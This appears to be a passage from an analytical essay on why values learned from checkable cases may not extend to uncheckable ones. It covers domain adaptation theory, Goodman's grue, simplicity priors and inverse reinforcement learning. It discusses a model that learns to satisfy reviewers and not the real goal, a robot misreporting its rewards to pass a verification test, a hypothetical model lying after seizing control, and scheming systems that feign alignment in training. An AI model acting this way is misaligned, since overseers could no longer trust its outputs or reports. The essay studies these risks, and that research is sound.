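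Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can guarantee when training and test cases come from different distributions. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to work for a new user. They call the distribution of the training cases the source and that of the later cases the target. For learned values, we can take checkable cases as the source and uncheckable cases as the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in a class H satisfies

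ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D + 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′) + λ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of uncheckable cases on which h gives the wrong verdict.
- ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of checkable cases on which h is wrong. Developers can estimate it by having raters verify a random sample.
- D is the divergence, which measures how different the two kinds of case look to the functions in H. Take two functions in H and compare how often they disagree on source cases with how often they disagree on target cases. D is twice the largest gap that any pair produces, so ½D lies between 0 and 1. Estimating it takes samples from both distributions, but no correct verdicts.
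- The square-root term allows for chance in estimating D from m′ cases of each kind. It shrinks as m′ grows. It increases with d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of H, which is the largest number of cases to which the functions in H can give every possible combination of verdicts.
- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single function in H achieves.

Developers can estimate the source error and the divergence, and they can shrink the sampling term by collecting more cases. But λ includes an error rate on uncheckable cases, so in general they cannot estimate it without correct verdicts on those cases. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. This is reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree about what spam is and the new user can mark a few messages to check the assumption, but nobody can check it that way when the cases themselves are uncheckable.

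The bank example shows how λ and the divergence are related. The source is the three small proposals and the target is the two large ones, with equal weights within each group. All five proposals are known in advance, so the sampling term drops out.

| Functions in H | Source error | ½D | λ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intended function only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
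| Approve-both rival only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reverse-both rival only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If H contains all four functions, the bank knows that λ is 0 even without verdicts on the large programs, because one of the four must be correct. However, the intended function and the reverse-both rival always agree on the small proposals and always disagree on the large ones, so the divergence is as large as it can be and the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100 percent. Reducing H to a single function makes the divergence zero. But then the bank can't tell from the source error or the divergence whether it has kept the right function, because the last three rows differ only in λ and in the bound that depends on it.

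If people apply the same values to both kinds of case, the correct verdict on any given case stays the same even when the distribution of cases changes. Machine learning calls this assumption covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it does not guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks verdicts on target cases. Adding a small divergence or a small λ, but not both, is still not enough.

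In the simplest example, twelve points on a line alternate between source and target. The correct verdict is 0 for every source point and 1 for every target point. The learner can choose only a cutoff, with a verdict of 1 below it and 0 above it. Because the points alternate, any cutoff splits the source and target points in nearly the same proportions. Yet a cutoff that gives the correct verdict on all six source points gives the wrong one on at least five of the six target points.

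Data without verdicts can still be useful. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be target cases without verdicts. A developer in such a setting would benefit from collecting many uncheckable programs, but only if the assumptions connecting them to the checked ones were true.

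### When a finite test is enough

Under stronger assumptions, a short test can certify an agent's values even for cases outside the test. Brown, Schneider and colleagues looked for such a test in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). In their model, a reward function assigns a number to every state a robot can reach. A robot is exactly aligned if it behaves as well as possible according to the human's reward function.

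Their main theorem makes two assumptions about the robot. It is rational, which means that it always takes an action with the highest expected long-run reward according to its own reward function. And that reward function is a weighted sum of k features that the robot shares with the human:

R′(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s and w₁ is its weight.

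For example, suppose a robot scores programs by a weighted sum of two features, the money they save in millions of dollars and the number of security holes they contain. A tester asks for two scores. A program that saves one million and has no holes gets 1, and one that saves one million and has one hole gets −4. The weights must then be 1 for savings and −5 for holes, which fixes the score of every other program. A program that saves three million and has two holes gets 3 − 10 = −7, even if it is too long for anyone to read. In general, k scores are enough for k features if the tester picks suitable states.

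The tester still has to find out whether these weights lead to the right behavior. Brown and colleagues derive a list of inequalities from the human's reward function. Each inequality requires the robot's weights to rank an action that is best in some state under that function above one that is not. A robot whose weights satisfy all of them is exactly aligned in that environment.

Questions about preferences can replace questions about scores. In one small grid world, the human's reward function gives 50 points for a green goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square. Two questions are enough to certify any rational robot that uses the same features: whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to blue ones.

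This result depends on the robot being rational. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who assumes nothing about how a robot chooses cannot certify exact alignment from any finite number of observed actions. A robot that acts at random might happen to pick a good action every time the tester looks. A rational robot's actions all come from one reward function, so its answers in a few states constrain what it will do in others. Stuart Armstrong has proved a related no-free-lunch result, that an observer cannot infer people's preferences from their behavior without assuming something about how they choose. Brown and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the robot answers accurately, so a robot that misreported its rewards could pass.

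In the bank example, each check only halved the number of functions that fit. But if the function is a weighted sum of k shared features, only the k weights have to be found, however many cases there are.

A second theorem lacks these features. It gives a two-query test that certifies a rational robot, to within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and human reward function. But each query is an environment that the tester can design freely, and the answer is the robot's complete policy, meaning its action in every state. The tester must also know the human's reward for every state, so the theorem applies only where every state can be checked.

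People usually can't write down their reward functions, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from stated preferences in a driving simulation. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests classified robots with 100 percent accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions. In a first pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72 percent accurate.

Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption but think it may be reasonable. The features can be very complicated, such as those a neural network learns, and a robot can detect when its features fail to explain what people tell it and ask for new input. That would help if the robot had no feature for security holes, but not if it had one that counted only the holes a reviewer would find. On every program that reviewers can check, this count equals the true one, so the robot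 gives the expected scores in the test and its features explain everything the reviewers tell it. If the two holes in the long program are too obscure for any reviewer to find, the robot scores that program 3 instead of −7.

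## Why preferring simple hypotheses does not settle the choice

A rule that counts every security hole in a program seems simpler than one that counts only the holes a reviewer would find, because the second rule also needs a description of reviewers. If learners favor simple rules, they might arrive at the intended value function for that reason alone. Scientists often choose this way between hypotheses that fit their data equally well, a practice philosophers call Occam's razor.

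Preferring simple hypotheses helps rule out patternless ones. A function whose verdicts on 1,000 unchecked proposals match 1,000 coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits to write down, whereas a short rule can cover them all. Simplicity helps less in choosing between two short rules, such as "good" and "what a human rater would approve", because which is shorter depends on the language they are written in. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that simplicity also doesn't separate people's goals from their mistakes when a system learns from what people do instead of from verified verdicts.

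### Green and grue define each other

The obvious complaint about "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second invented word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our words like this:

x is green if and only if x is examined before t and grue, or x is not examined before t and bleen.

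x is blue if and only if x is examined before t and bleen, or x is not examined before t and grue.

The table shows that these definitions pick out the right things.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

For a speaker whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, explains that the two sets of definitions consist of the same sentences with the words exchanged, so any formal point in favor of "green" has a counterpart in favor of "grue". We might object that two grue emeralds don't match if one is green and the other blue, but this speaker can object that two green emeralds don't match if one is grue and the other bleen.

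"Good" and "approved" are related in the same way. Raters judge a case correctly when they approve something good or reject something bad. So we can define "approved" as "good and judged correctly, or bad and judged wrongly", and "good" as "approved and judged correctly, or rejected and judged wrongly". The two definitions are equally long. Counting every hole seemed simpler only because we started with the idea of a hole and added the reviewer afterwards.

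### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the most general measure of simplicity in 1965. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that produces x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces them is much shorter than one that lists them. The complexity of a value function is the length of the shortest program that takes any case and returns the function's verdict.

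The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two languages L and M in which one can write every possible program, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a translator, written in L, that runs programs written in M. Putting this translator in front of the shortest M program for x gives an L program for x, so K_L(x) is at most K_M(x) plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. This length doesn't depend on x, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the choice of languages can make it arbitrarily large.

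A constant of 500 bits can reverse the order of two value functions. Suppose two languages differ in a single built-in instruction. The first has FLAW, which reports whether a program contains a security hole, and the second has NOTICE, which reports whether a reviewer would find one. Defining NOTICE in the first language takes 300 bits, most of them describing how reviewers work, and defining FLAW in the second takes 500. Either value function takes 20 bits once the right instruction is available.

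| Language | Intended function | Approval rule | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| With FLAW built in | 20 bits | 320 bits | intended function, 300 bits |
| With NOTICE built in | 520 bits | 20 bits | approval rule, 500 bits |

Switching languages changes each complexity in the table by at most 500 bits, as the theorem requires. A common way to turn complexities into probabilities is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. A user of the first language would then favor the intended function by 2^300 to 1, while a user of the second would favor the approval rule by 2^500 to 1.

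With enough data, a constant stops mattering if the wrong hypothesis eventually makes wrong predictions about something observable. Each wrong prediction counts as evidence against it, so in the long run the data outweigh a head start of any fixed size. The usual defense of preferring simple hypotheses relies on this. But a rival value function never makes a wrong prediction on a checked case, so a million more checks of the same kind would leave its head start at 500 bits.

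Requiring that simplicity be measured in a reasonable language, such as Python, does not settle the choice either. Python has neither FLAW nor NOTICE built in, and "green" is much easier to write in it than "grue", which needs a clock. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. Even in Python, which value function is simpler depends on whether it takes more code to define a security hole or to define what a reviewer would notice, and nobody has written either program in full. A neural network also doesn't store its rules in Python, so a rule that is short in Python may not be short for the network.

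### Entrenchment

Goodman accepted that nothing in the form of the two words favors "green", and he appealed instead to their history. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is much better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he let the one with the better-entrenched predicate override the other.

Luigi Scorzato collects several objections in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. It isn't clear when a past prediction used the same hypothesis, or how to count the uses. He asks whether an experiment he can repeat thousands of times a day at home should weigh as much as one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Even where the count is clear, the rule can wrongly favor an old theory with many patches over a new one that is simple and accurate.

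Entrenchment would exclude "grue", but "approved", like "good", has a long record of use in predictions. Merchants and politicians have long predicted what other people would approve, and could check their predictions against sales and votes. People have also long made predictions about what is good, but nobody could settle whether many of those were right. Both words are therefore well entrenched if entrenchment depends only on use, and "approved" may be better entrenched if it depends on confirmed success.

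### Norton's dilemma

Norton thinks the symmetry between "green" and "grue" defeats the riddle instead of supporting it. If the symmetry extends to every relevant fact, nothing distinguishes the hypotheses, and we have good reason to regard them as one hypothesis in two notations. If it doesn't, some further fact separates them, and a good account of induction can use that fact.

For the case of complete symmetry, Norton imagines that every length and duration doubles overnight while every mass halves. He leaves out gravity because it would reveal the change. The remaining laws of physics would look the same. Described in this way, an emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz yesterday reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz today, but every clock and prism has changed to match. Norton concludes that only the units have changed. "All emeralds are green" and its strange counterpart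 would then state the same fact, and the evidence should support them equally.

Real gems of the same type, however, generally share their physical properties, including color, and don't share properties like grue. Norton illustrates this with imaginary emeralds shaped like left or right hands. He calls an emerald "reft-handed" if it is right-handed and examined before t, or left-handed and examined later. A glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits the others, but a glove that fits a reft-handed emerald examined before t won't fit one examined afterwards. He thinks the riddle defeats only the naive method of induction that generalizes from any predicate.

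Norton doesn't claim to have shown how to choose between continuations of a pattern, which is the old problem of induction, and what we know about gems rests on further inductions in chemistry. He argues more broadly that local facts, not universal rules, justify inductive inferences. Scorzato objects that this position doesn't identify the unstated assumptions that scientists rely on.

"Good" and "approved" describe different facts, because a hole in a payment system lets thieves in whether or not a reviewer approved the code. How to extend the checked verdicts must therefore depend on other facts. Raters approved or rejected every case in the record, which supports predictions about what the same raters would approve next. Extending the verdicts as judgments of what is good requires a different fact, that the raters are also right about the new kind of case, and nobody has established this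 for uncheckable cases. The raters did mean to report what was good, which favors the intended function, but a learner would need to know about that intention and treat it as a reason.

### Natural regions and natural properties

Other philosophers have tried to find something in the world that makes one language better than another. Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that we represent objects as points in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. In his account, a natural property is a convex region of this space, which means it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

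To apply this to emeralds, take hue as one dimension and the time of first examination as another. "Green" covers the same band of hues at all times, so its region is convex. "Grue" covers the green band before t and the blue band afterwards. A line from a green stone examined a year before t to a blue stone examined a day after t passes through points where the hue is already blue but the time is still before t. Stones at those points are not grue, so the region for "grue" isn't convex.

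Scorzato finds this requirement both too strong and too weak. Physics relies on concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and the choice of a space for them is too arbitrary to decide anything. Someone can also use only convex properties and still build an absurd theory from a crude general law and a long list of exceptions.

Convexity does not exclude the approval rule. Take the earlier scoring rule, which gives a program one point for each million dollars it saves and subtracts five for each hole. If a program saves s million and contains v holes that a reviewer would find and h holes that no reviewer would find, the two rules are:

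- The program is good if s − 5(v + h) > 0.
- Raters approve the program if s − 5v > 0.

Each condition picks out everything on one side of a plane, so both regions are convex. But the two conditions classify the long program from the earlier example differently. That program has two holes that no reviewer would find.

The American philosopher David Lewis located the difference in the properties themselves. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another, whatever words people use. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. If he is right, there is a privileged language for measuring simplicity. Lewis used it to block the trick of making any theory look simple by coining a predicate F that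 applies to everything exactly when the theory is true, and then restating the theory as "everything is F".

The usual worry is how anyone could know which properties are perfectly natural. Physics is the best guide, but it already relies on induction. Even if we had the list, a definition of "good" or "approved" in terms of properties such as mass and charge would be far too long to write. Lewis's later account of value does not make the two definitions easier to compare. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), he proposed, roughly, that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions of imagining it fully. On this view, "good" and "approved" both describe people's reactions and differ only in the conditions, and a full description of the ideal conditions may be no shorter than a description of the conditions a reviewer ordinarily works in.

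Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, deny that induction needs natural properties, though they find that such properties help when samples are small. How the sample is drawn matters more. Their simulations drew 100 objects at random from 10,000 and compared a property's frequency in the sample with its frequency overall. For any property that was independent of the draw, however arbitrary, the average gap was less than 0.04. They then tried a property like grue, which an object has if it is in the sample and G, or outside the sample and not G. When every object is G, every sampled object has this property and no other object does, so the gap is 0.99.

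They conclude that ordinary properties support reliable inferences if the sampling is random and doesn't change the objects, while properties like grue do not. For learned values, "approved" meets these conditions more easily than "good" does. A developer can draw programs at random, including payment systems, and accurately record whether reviewers approve them. Nobody can draw a similar sample of correct verdicts, because some of the programs can't be checked.

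However, random sampling is not always enough. Thorn and Schurz discuss a device that takes a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1, much as a value function returns yes or no for each case. They hold that even a function that fits 1,000 random trials cannot be projected to untried numbers without background knowledge about what such devices are likely to compute.

### Scorzato's proposal

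*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, which Scorzato first released in July 2025, approaches the problem through measurement. He begins with a trick much like the one that worried Lewis: anyone can invent a symbol Ξ that sums up all the assumptions of a theory, and then state the theory as Ξ = 0. If simplicity means having few assumptions, no theory could be simpler. Scorzato replies that the short version is equivalent to the original only if people can measure Ξ as precisely as the original quantities.

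He requires a direct measurement to give a value with a single connected range of error around it. A single thermometer reading can't show that a room is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees". If someone examines an emerald close to t and the clock is slightly uncertain, the stone's color has one range of error, but its place on a scale from grue to bleen has two separate ranges. Long after t, someone who finds a box of green emeralds with no record of when they were first examined can see that they are green but can't tell whether they are grue. People therefore have to infer whether something is grue from color and time, and a theory that uses "grue" has to include that extra step.

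Scorzato defines the epistemic complexity of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest formulation that is equivalent to it both logically and in what people can measure. Because he takes the minimum over all languages, the result doesn't depend on any one of them. He claims that this measure, together with accuracy, describes which theories scientists agree to reject. He doesn't argue that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

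His example from outside physics is a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters have to assume that people who say they have lived there always lie. They could hide this assumption by inventing a word for "people who don't claim to have lived in Bielefeld" and using it everywhere in place of "people". But then researchers running a survey on any subject would have to ask respondents whether they had lived in Bielefeld, and no such records exist.

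One can object that the dependence on language has only moved, because Scorzato lets each theory choose, within his condition, which quantities count as directly measurable. He admits that the boundary is largely conventional. He also writes about scientific theories, not values, so applying his condition to learned values is speculative. If we do apply it, the result is unwelcome, because approval is easy to measure (a rater presses a button and the system records it), while no one has an instrument that measures whether a program is good in uncheckable cases. The developers who want the intended function therefore lack the records they need, as the conspiracy theorists do in the Bielefeld example.

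### Inferring goals from behavior

A system can try to infer what people want from what they do instead of from their verdicts, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Early methods assumed that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer their goals and their mistakes at the same time.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The result is a policy π, which specifies an action for every state. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

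p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help.

Without further assumptions, every reward function R fits π, because one can pair R with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. An agent that tries to serve the person then has no safe choice. Suppose it must pick between two actions, one worth 1 to the person and the other −1, without knowing which is which. Picking one outright could leave the person 2 points worse off than the best choice would, and a coin toss leaves them 1 point worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

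This is another no-free-lunch result, and people usually deal with those by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work here, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest. Suppose a lenient reviewer at the bank approves Spelling, rejects Refunds, and approves Encryption without noticing its security hole.

| Reading of the reviewer | What the reviewer wants | How the reviewer chooses |
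|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | sound programs | approves a program if inspection shows no fault |
| Fully rational | exactly the choices made | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | the opposite of every choice made | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | nothing | follows a fixed policy whatever the reward |

The fully rational pair uses a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, reproduces π exactly. The anti-rational pair uses −R_π and a planner that takes the action with the lowest reward. The action that π selects has a reward of −1 and all others have 0, so this planner also reproduces π. The indifferent pair combines a reward of 0 for everything with a planner that returns π whatever the reward.

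### Why the absurd pairs are so simple

Any pair that fits the person contains the policy, because applying p to R produces π. A short program can do this, so for some small number a,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

In the other direction, a short program can turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. For some small number b,

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + b.

Together these give

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

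This is true of every pair that fits, including the simplest one. If a and b add up to 200 bits, each absurd pair is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest explanation of the person. A human policy might take billions of bits to describe, so a 200-bit difference is negligible.

The proof depends on a language in which these conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language that gives the reasonable pair the code "0" and every other pair an enormously long code. But the conversions only require operations such as applying a function, reversing a sign and picking the largest of several numbers, which take little code in any ordinary programming language.

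They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake, so the policy alone may not determine how to divide it into goals and errors. The conjecture is plausible, but the proof doesn't need it, because simplicity already fails to choose between the pairs if the absurd ones are about as simple as the reasonable one.

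We can also reverse the sign of the reward function in the reasonable pair and add a step to the planner that reverses it back before acting. The new pair produces the same behavior and its description is only a few bits longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

A poker example shows that this can happen with a believable person. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will. These two goals are exact opposites here. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head might see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner. However,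 that person would have to know what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is itself difficult to work out in a human brain.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their result still holds if complexity also includes running time, given a planner that can read the program for a reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination of them could still meet the requirement, such as one that treats the person as indifferent in half the states and fully rational in the rest.

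### Whether modest assumptions are enough

The natural reply to the theorem is that a few modest assumptions about human rationality exclude the absurd pairs, since nobody seriously thinks that people want nothing or always defeat their own purposes. Researchers have already built systems that assume certain biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and then infer both the size of the bias and the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann are sympathetic to this reply. They see a lot of room between assuming near-perfect rationality and assuming only simplicity, and they hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer what people want.

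Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, though, because no amount of observation could establish them. They compare their result to Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by saying that people share the necessary assumptions, not that they learned them from behavior.

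The argument is stronger against some absurd pairs than others. If we assume only that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, we can exclude the anti-rational and indifferent readings without calling any particular choice a mistake. This assumption looks more like a general claim about human competence than a judgment about what is good. But it doesn't exclude the fully rational reading, on which people always get what they want. To exclude that reading, we have to call some choices mistakes. If we say the reviewer was wrong to approve Encryption, we are saying that the reviewer wanted sound programs and not merely to approve whatever looked sound. That is a judgment about the reviewer's values, as Armstrong maintains.

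One way to avoid such judgments is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time in the environment where humans evolved. This could provide independent evidence about human planners. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

It is still uncertain how many assumptions a system would need. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others rank moral values above tastes, or specify how to extend preferences to unexpected situations. They think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand, and that programmers often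 add such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors.

They also simulated what happens to people when a system treats behavior as the goal. A recommender chose one of 1,000 videos a day for each of 150 simulated users. Whether a user finished a video depended equally on how well it suited the user's preferences and on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suited the user's weaknesses. When the recommender had data on both and picked the video each user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77 percent of the videos, but the average value to them was about −2.4, where 0 is the value of doing something else. When it picked the video closest to their preferences, they finished about 46 percent, and the average value was about +3. Because the difference between preferences and weaknesses is built into the simulation, it shows how much harm can come from treating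 behavior as fully rational, but not how to avoid that harm.

### From behavior to verified judgments

Verified judgments contain information that behavior lacks. When reviewers have established that rejecting Refunds is correct, a learner no longer has to infer whether the rejection reflects the reviewers' goals or an error. Gorman and Armstrong similarly write that learning values requires at least some labeled examples, which serve as normative assumptions.

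Such labels eliminate two of the three absurd readings. The anti-rational reading implies that reviewers want to approve Refunds and reject Spelling, which contradicts the verified verdicts. The indifferent reading implies that they have no preference either way, which also contradicts the verdicts. The fully rational reading survives because the reviewers chose correctly on the checked cases, so a reward for doing what they did agrees with every verified verdict. That reward is the approval rule again, and on Encryption it favors the lenient reviewer's approval.

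But the proof that this reading is about as simple as any other no longer applies. It assumed that every explanation of a person's behavior must reproduce the whole policy, mistakes included, and a learner that has to match only verified verdicts can leave the mistakes out. In the language with FLAW built in, the two readings are practically tied when they must explain all of the reviewers' behavior. The reasonable reading takes 320 bits, 20 for the reviewers' goal and 300 for the way they miss holes. The fully rational reading takes 320 bits for the approval rule and a few more for a planner that picks the highest reward. When only the verified verdicts must be matched, the intended function takes 20 bits and the approval rule still takes 320.

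So Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not show that simplicity fails to favor the intended function when every label is a verified verdict. The problem in that case is that simplicity depends on the language, because the approval rule is 500 bits shorter when NOTICE is built in. A learner that already has a detailed model of how people judge may be closer to this second language than to the first.

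The theorem becomes relevant again if developers add unverified ratings to the training data. Suppose they include the lenient reviewer's approval of Encryption and similar ratings of other large programs, and the learner has to reproduce all of them. It must then account for the reviewer's mistakes, either by representing sound programs as the goal and adding a description of what reviewers miss, or by representing approval as the goal. In the language with FLAW built in, each takes about 320 bits.

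## Whether many possible rivals make a wrong one likely

The number of rivals gives the chance that the bank's system has learned one of them only if training is equally likely to produce every value function that fits the bank's record, and there is a lot of evidence that it isn't. If it were, the chance would be three in four, because three of the four functions that fit are rivals. With 20 uncheckable cases instead of two, the chance would be above 99.9999 percent.

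### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, published a bold version of this reasoning in the journal *AI & Society*. He uses Goodman's riddle, along with Saul Kripke's related problem about what it means to follow a rule, to argue that nobody can reliably align a large language model with human values. He restated the argument for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It has roughly five steps:

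1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to infer what function a model has learned largely from its outputs and its internal activity.
2. At any time, researchers have observed the model in only a tiny part of the situations it could face.
3. For every aligned function that fits their observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well.
4. Researchers therefore can't know whether a model has learned a misaligned function until it misbehaves.
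5. Whatever the evidence, a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

In the Scientific American article, Arvan compares two functions. A model with the first always tells people the truth. A model with the second tells the truth only until it takes control of humanity, at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies to pursue its own goals. Everything a model did before that date fits both functions. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, but the argument works just as well with a later date.

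Steps 1 to 3 describe what is possible, and they are largely right. Looking inside a model doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that incompatible explanations of a model's internals can also fit all the evidence, and that researchers need further assumptions to choose between them.

Step 4 turns this possibility into a claim about knowledge, which follows if knowing that a model is aligned requires ruling out every alternative. By that standard, though, nobody knows that gravity will work next year. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes two theories that fit all past observations of gravity, one in which gravity stops in 2027 and another in which it stops in 2028. The questioner thinks we can safely trust the simplest explanation in physics but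 not with language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended effects.

One reply to the question uses the example of computer chips. In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Testing such a circuit on every pair of 64-bit numbers would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests a second, because there are 2^128 pairs. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, and according to the reply it has not had another major recall over a design error since.

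So a proof, like testing, could be a reason to trust a system. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do, and developers don't have one for good behavior, although engineers have one for division.

Arvan recommends controlling AI systems as societies control people, with police, armed forces and social practices that encourage good behavior and deter bad behavior. But expecting a system to respond to deterrence also relies on past observations. If we can't trust safety tests because there are infinitely many alternatives, we shouldn't trust deterrence either.

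Step 5 is a claim about likelihood, and it doesn't follow from the steps before it. Infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. If one rival has a probability of 1 in 2,000, the next 1 in 4,000, the next 1 in 8,000 and so on without end, their total probability is 1 in 1,000. The rivals on an endless list can't all be equally probable, because equal probabilities above zero would add up to more than 1. Arvan therefore needs a reason to think that training favors the misaligned functions, beyond the fact that there are more of them.

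In the magazine article, Arvan also writes that a misaligned model would probably hide its goals until it could do harm. Even if this is true, it does not show how likely a model is to be misaligned.

### The overfitting objection

A counting argument infers that something is probable because most of the possibilities are of that kind. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize one from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue other goals later. On this argument, a very wide range of goals could give a system a reason to scheme and so behave well during training, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do equally well. Most of the possible systems that do well in training are therefore schemers,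 and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should almost always overfit, matching their training data but failing on new cases. In their example, Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add two four-digit numbers using only 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all the training problems correctly, and nearly all of them give useless answers to the rest. If training picked one of these functions at random, we would expect it to get about 0.005 percent of new problems right, but the networks generalized.

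This random choice is Wolpert's uniform average applied to addition, so the networks' success shows that the average does not describe how training works. By the same count, larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse, at least when developers scale the training settings to match the width.

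Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other cases, so an inability to represent such functions doesn't explain why networks generalize. The researchers trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other cases. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53 percent of test cases right, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, even though the bad networks had parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) quite close to those of the good one.

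### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Joseph Bertrand published an example in 1889 about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the two ends of the chord at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from inside the circle.

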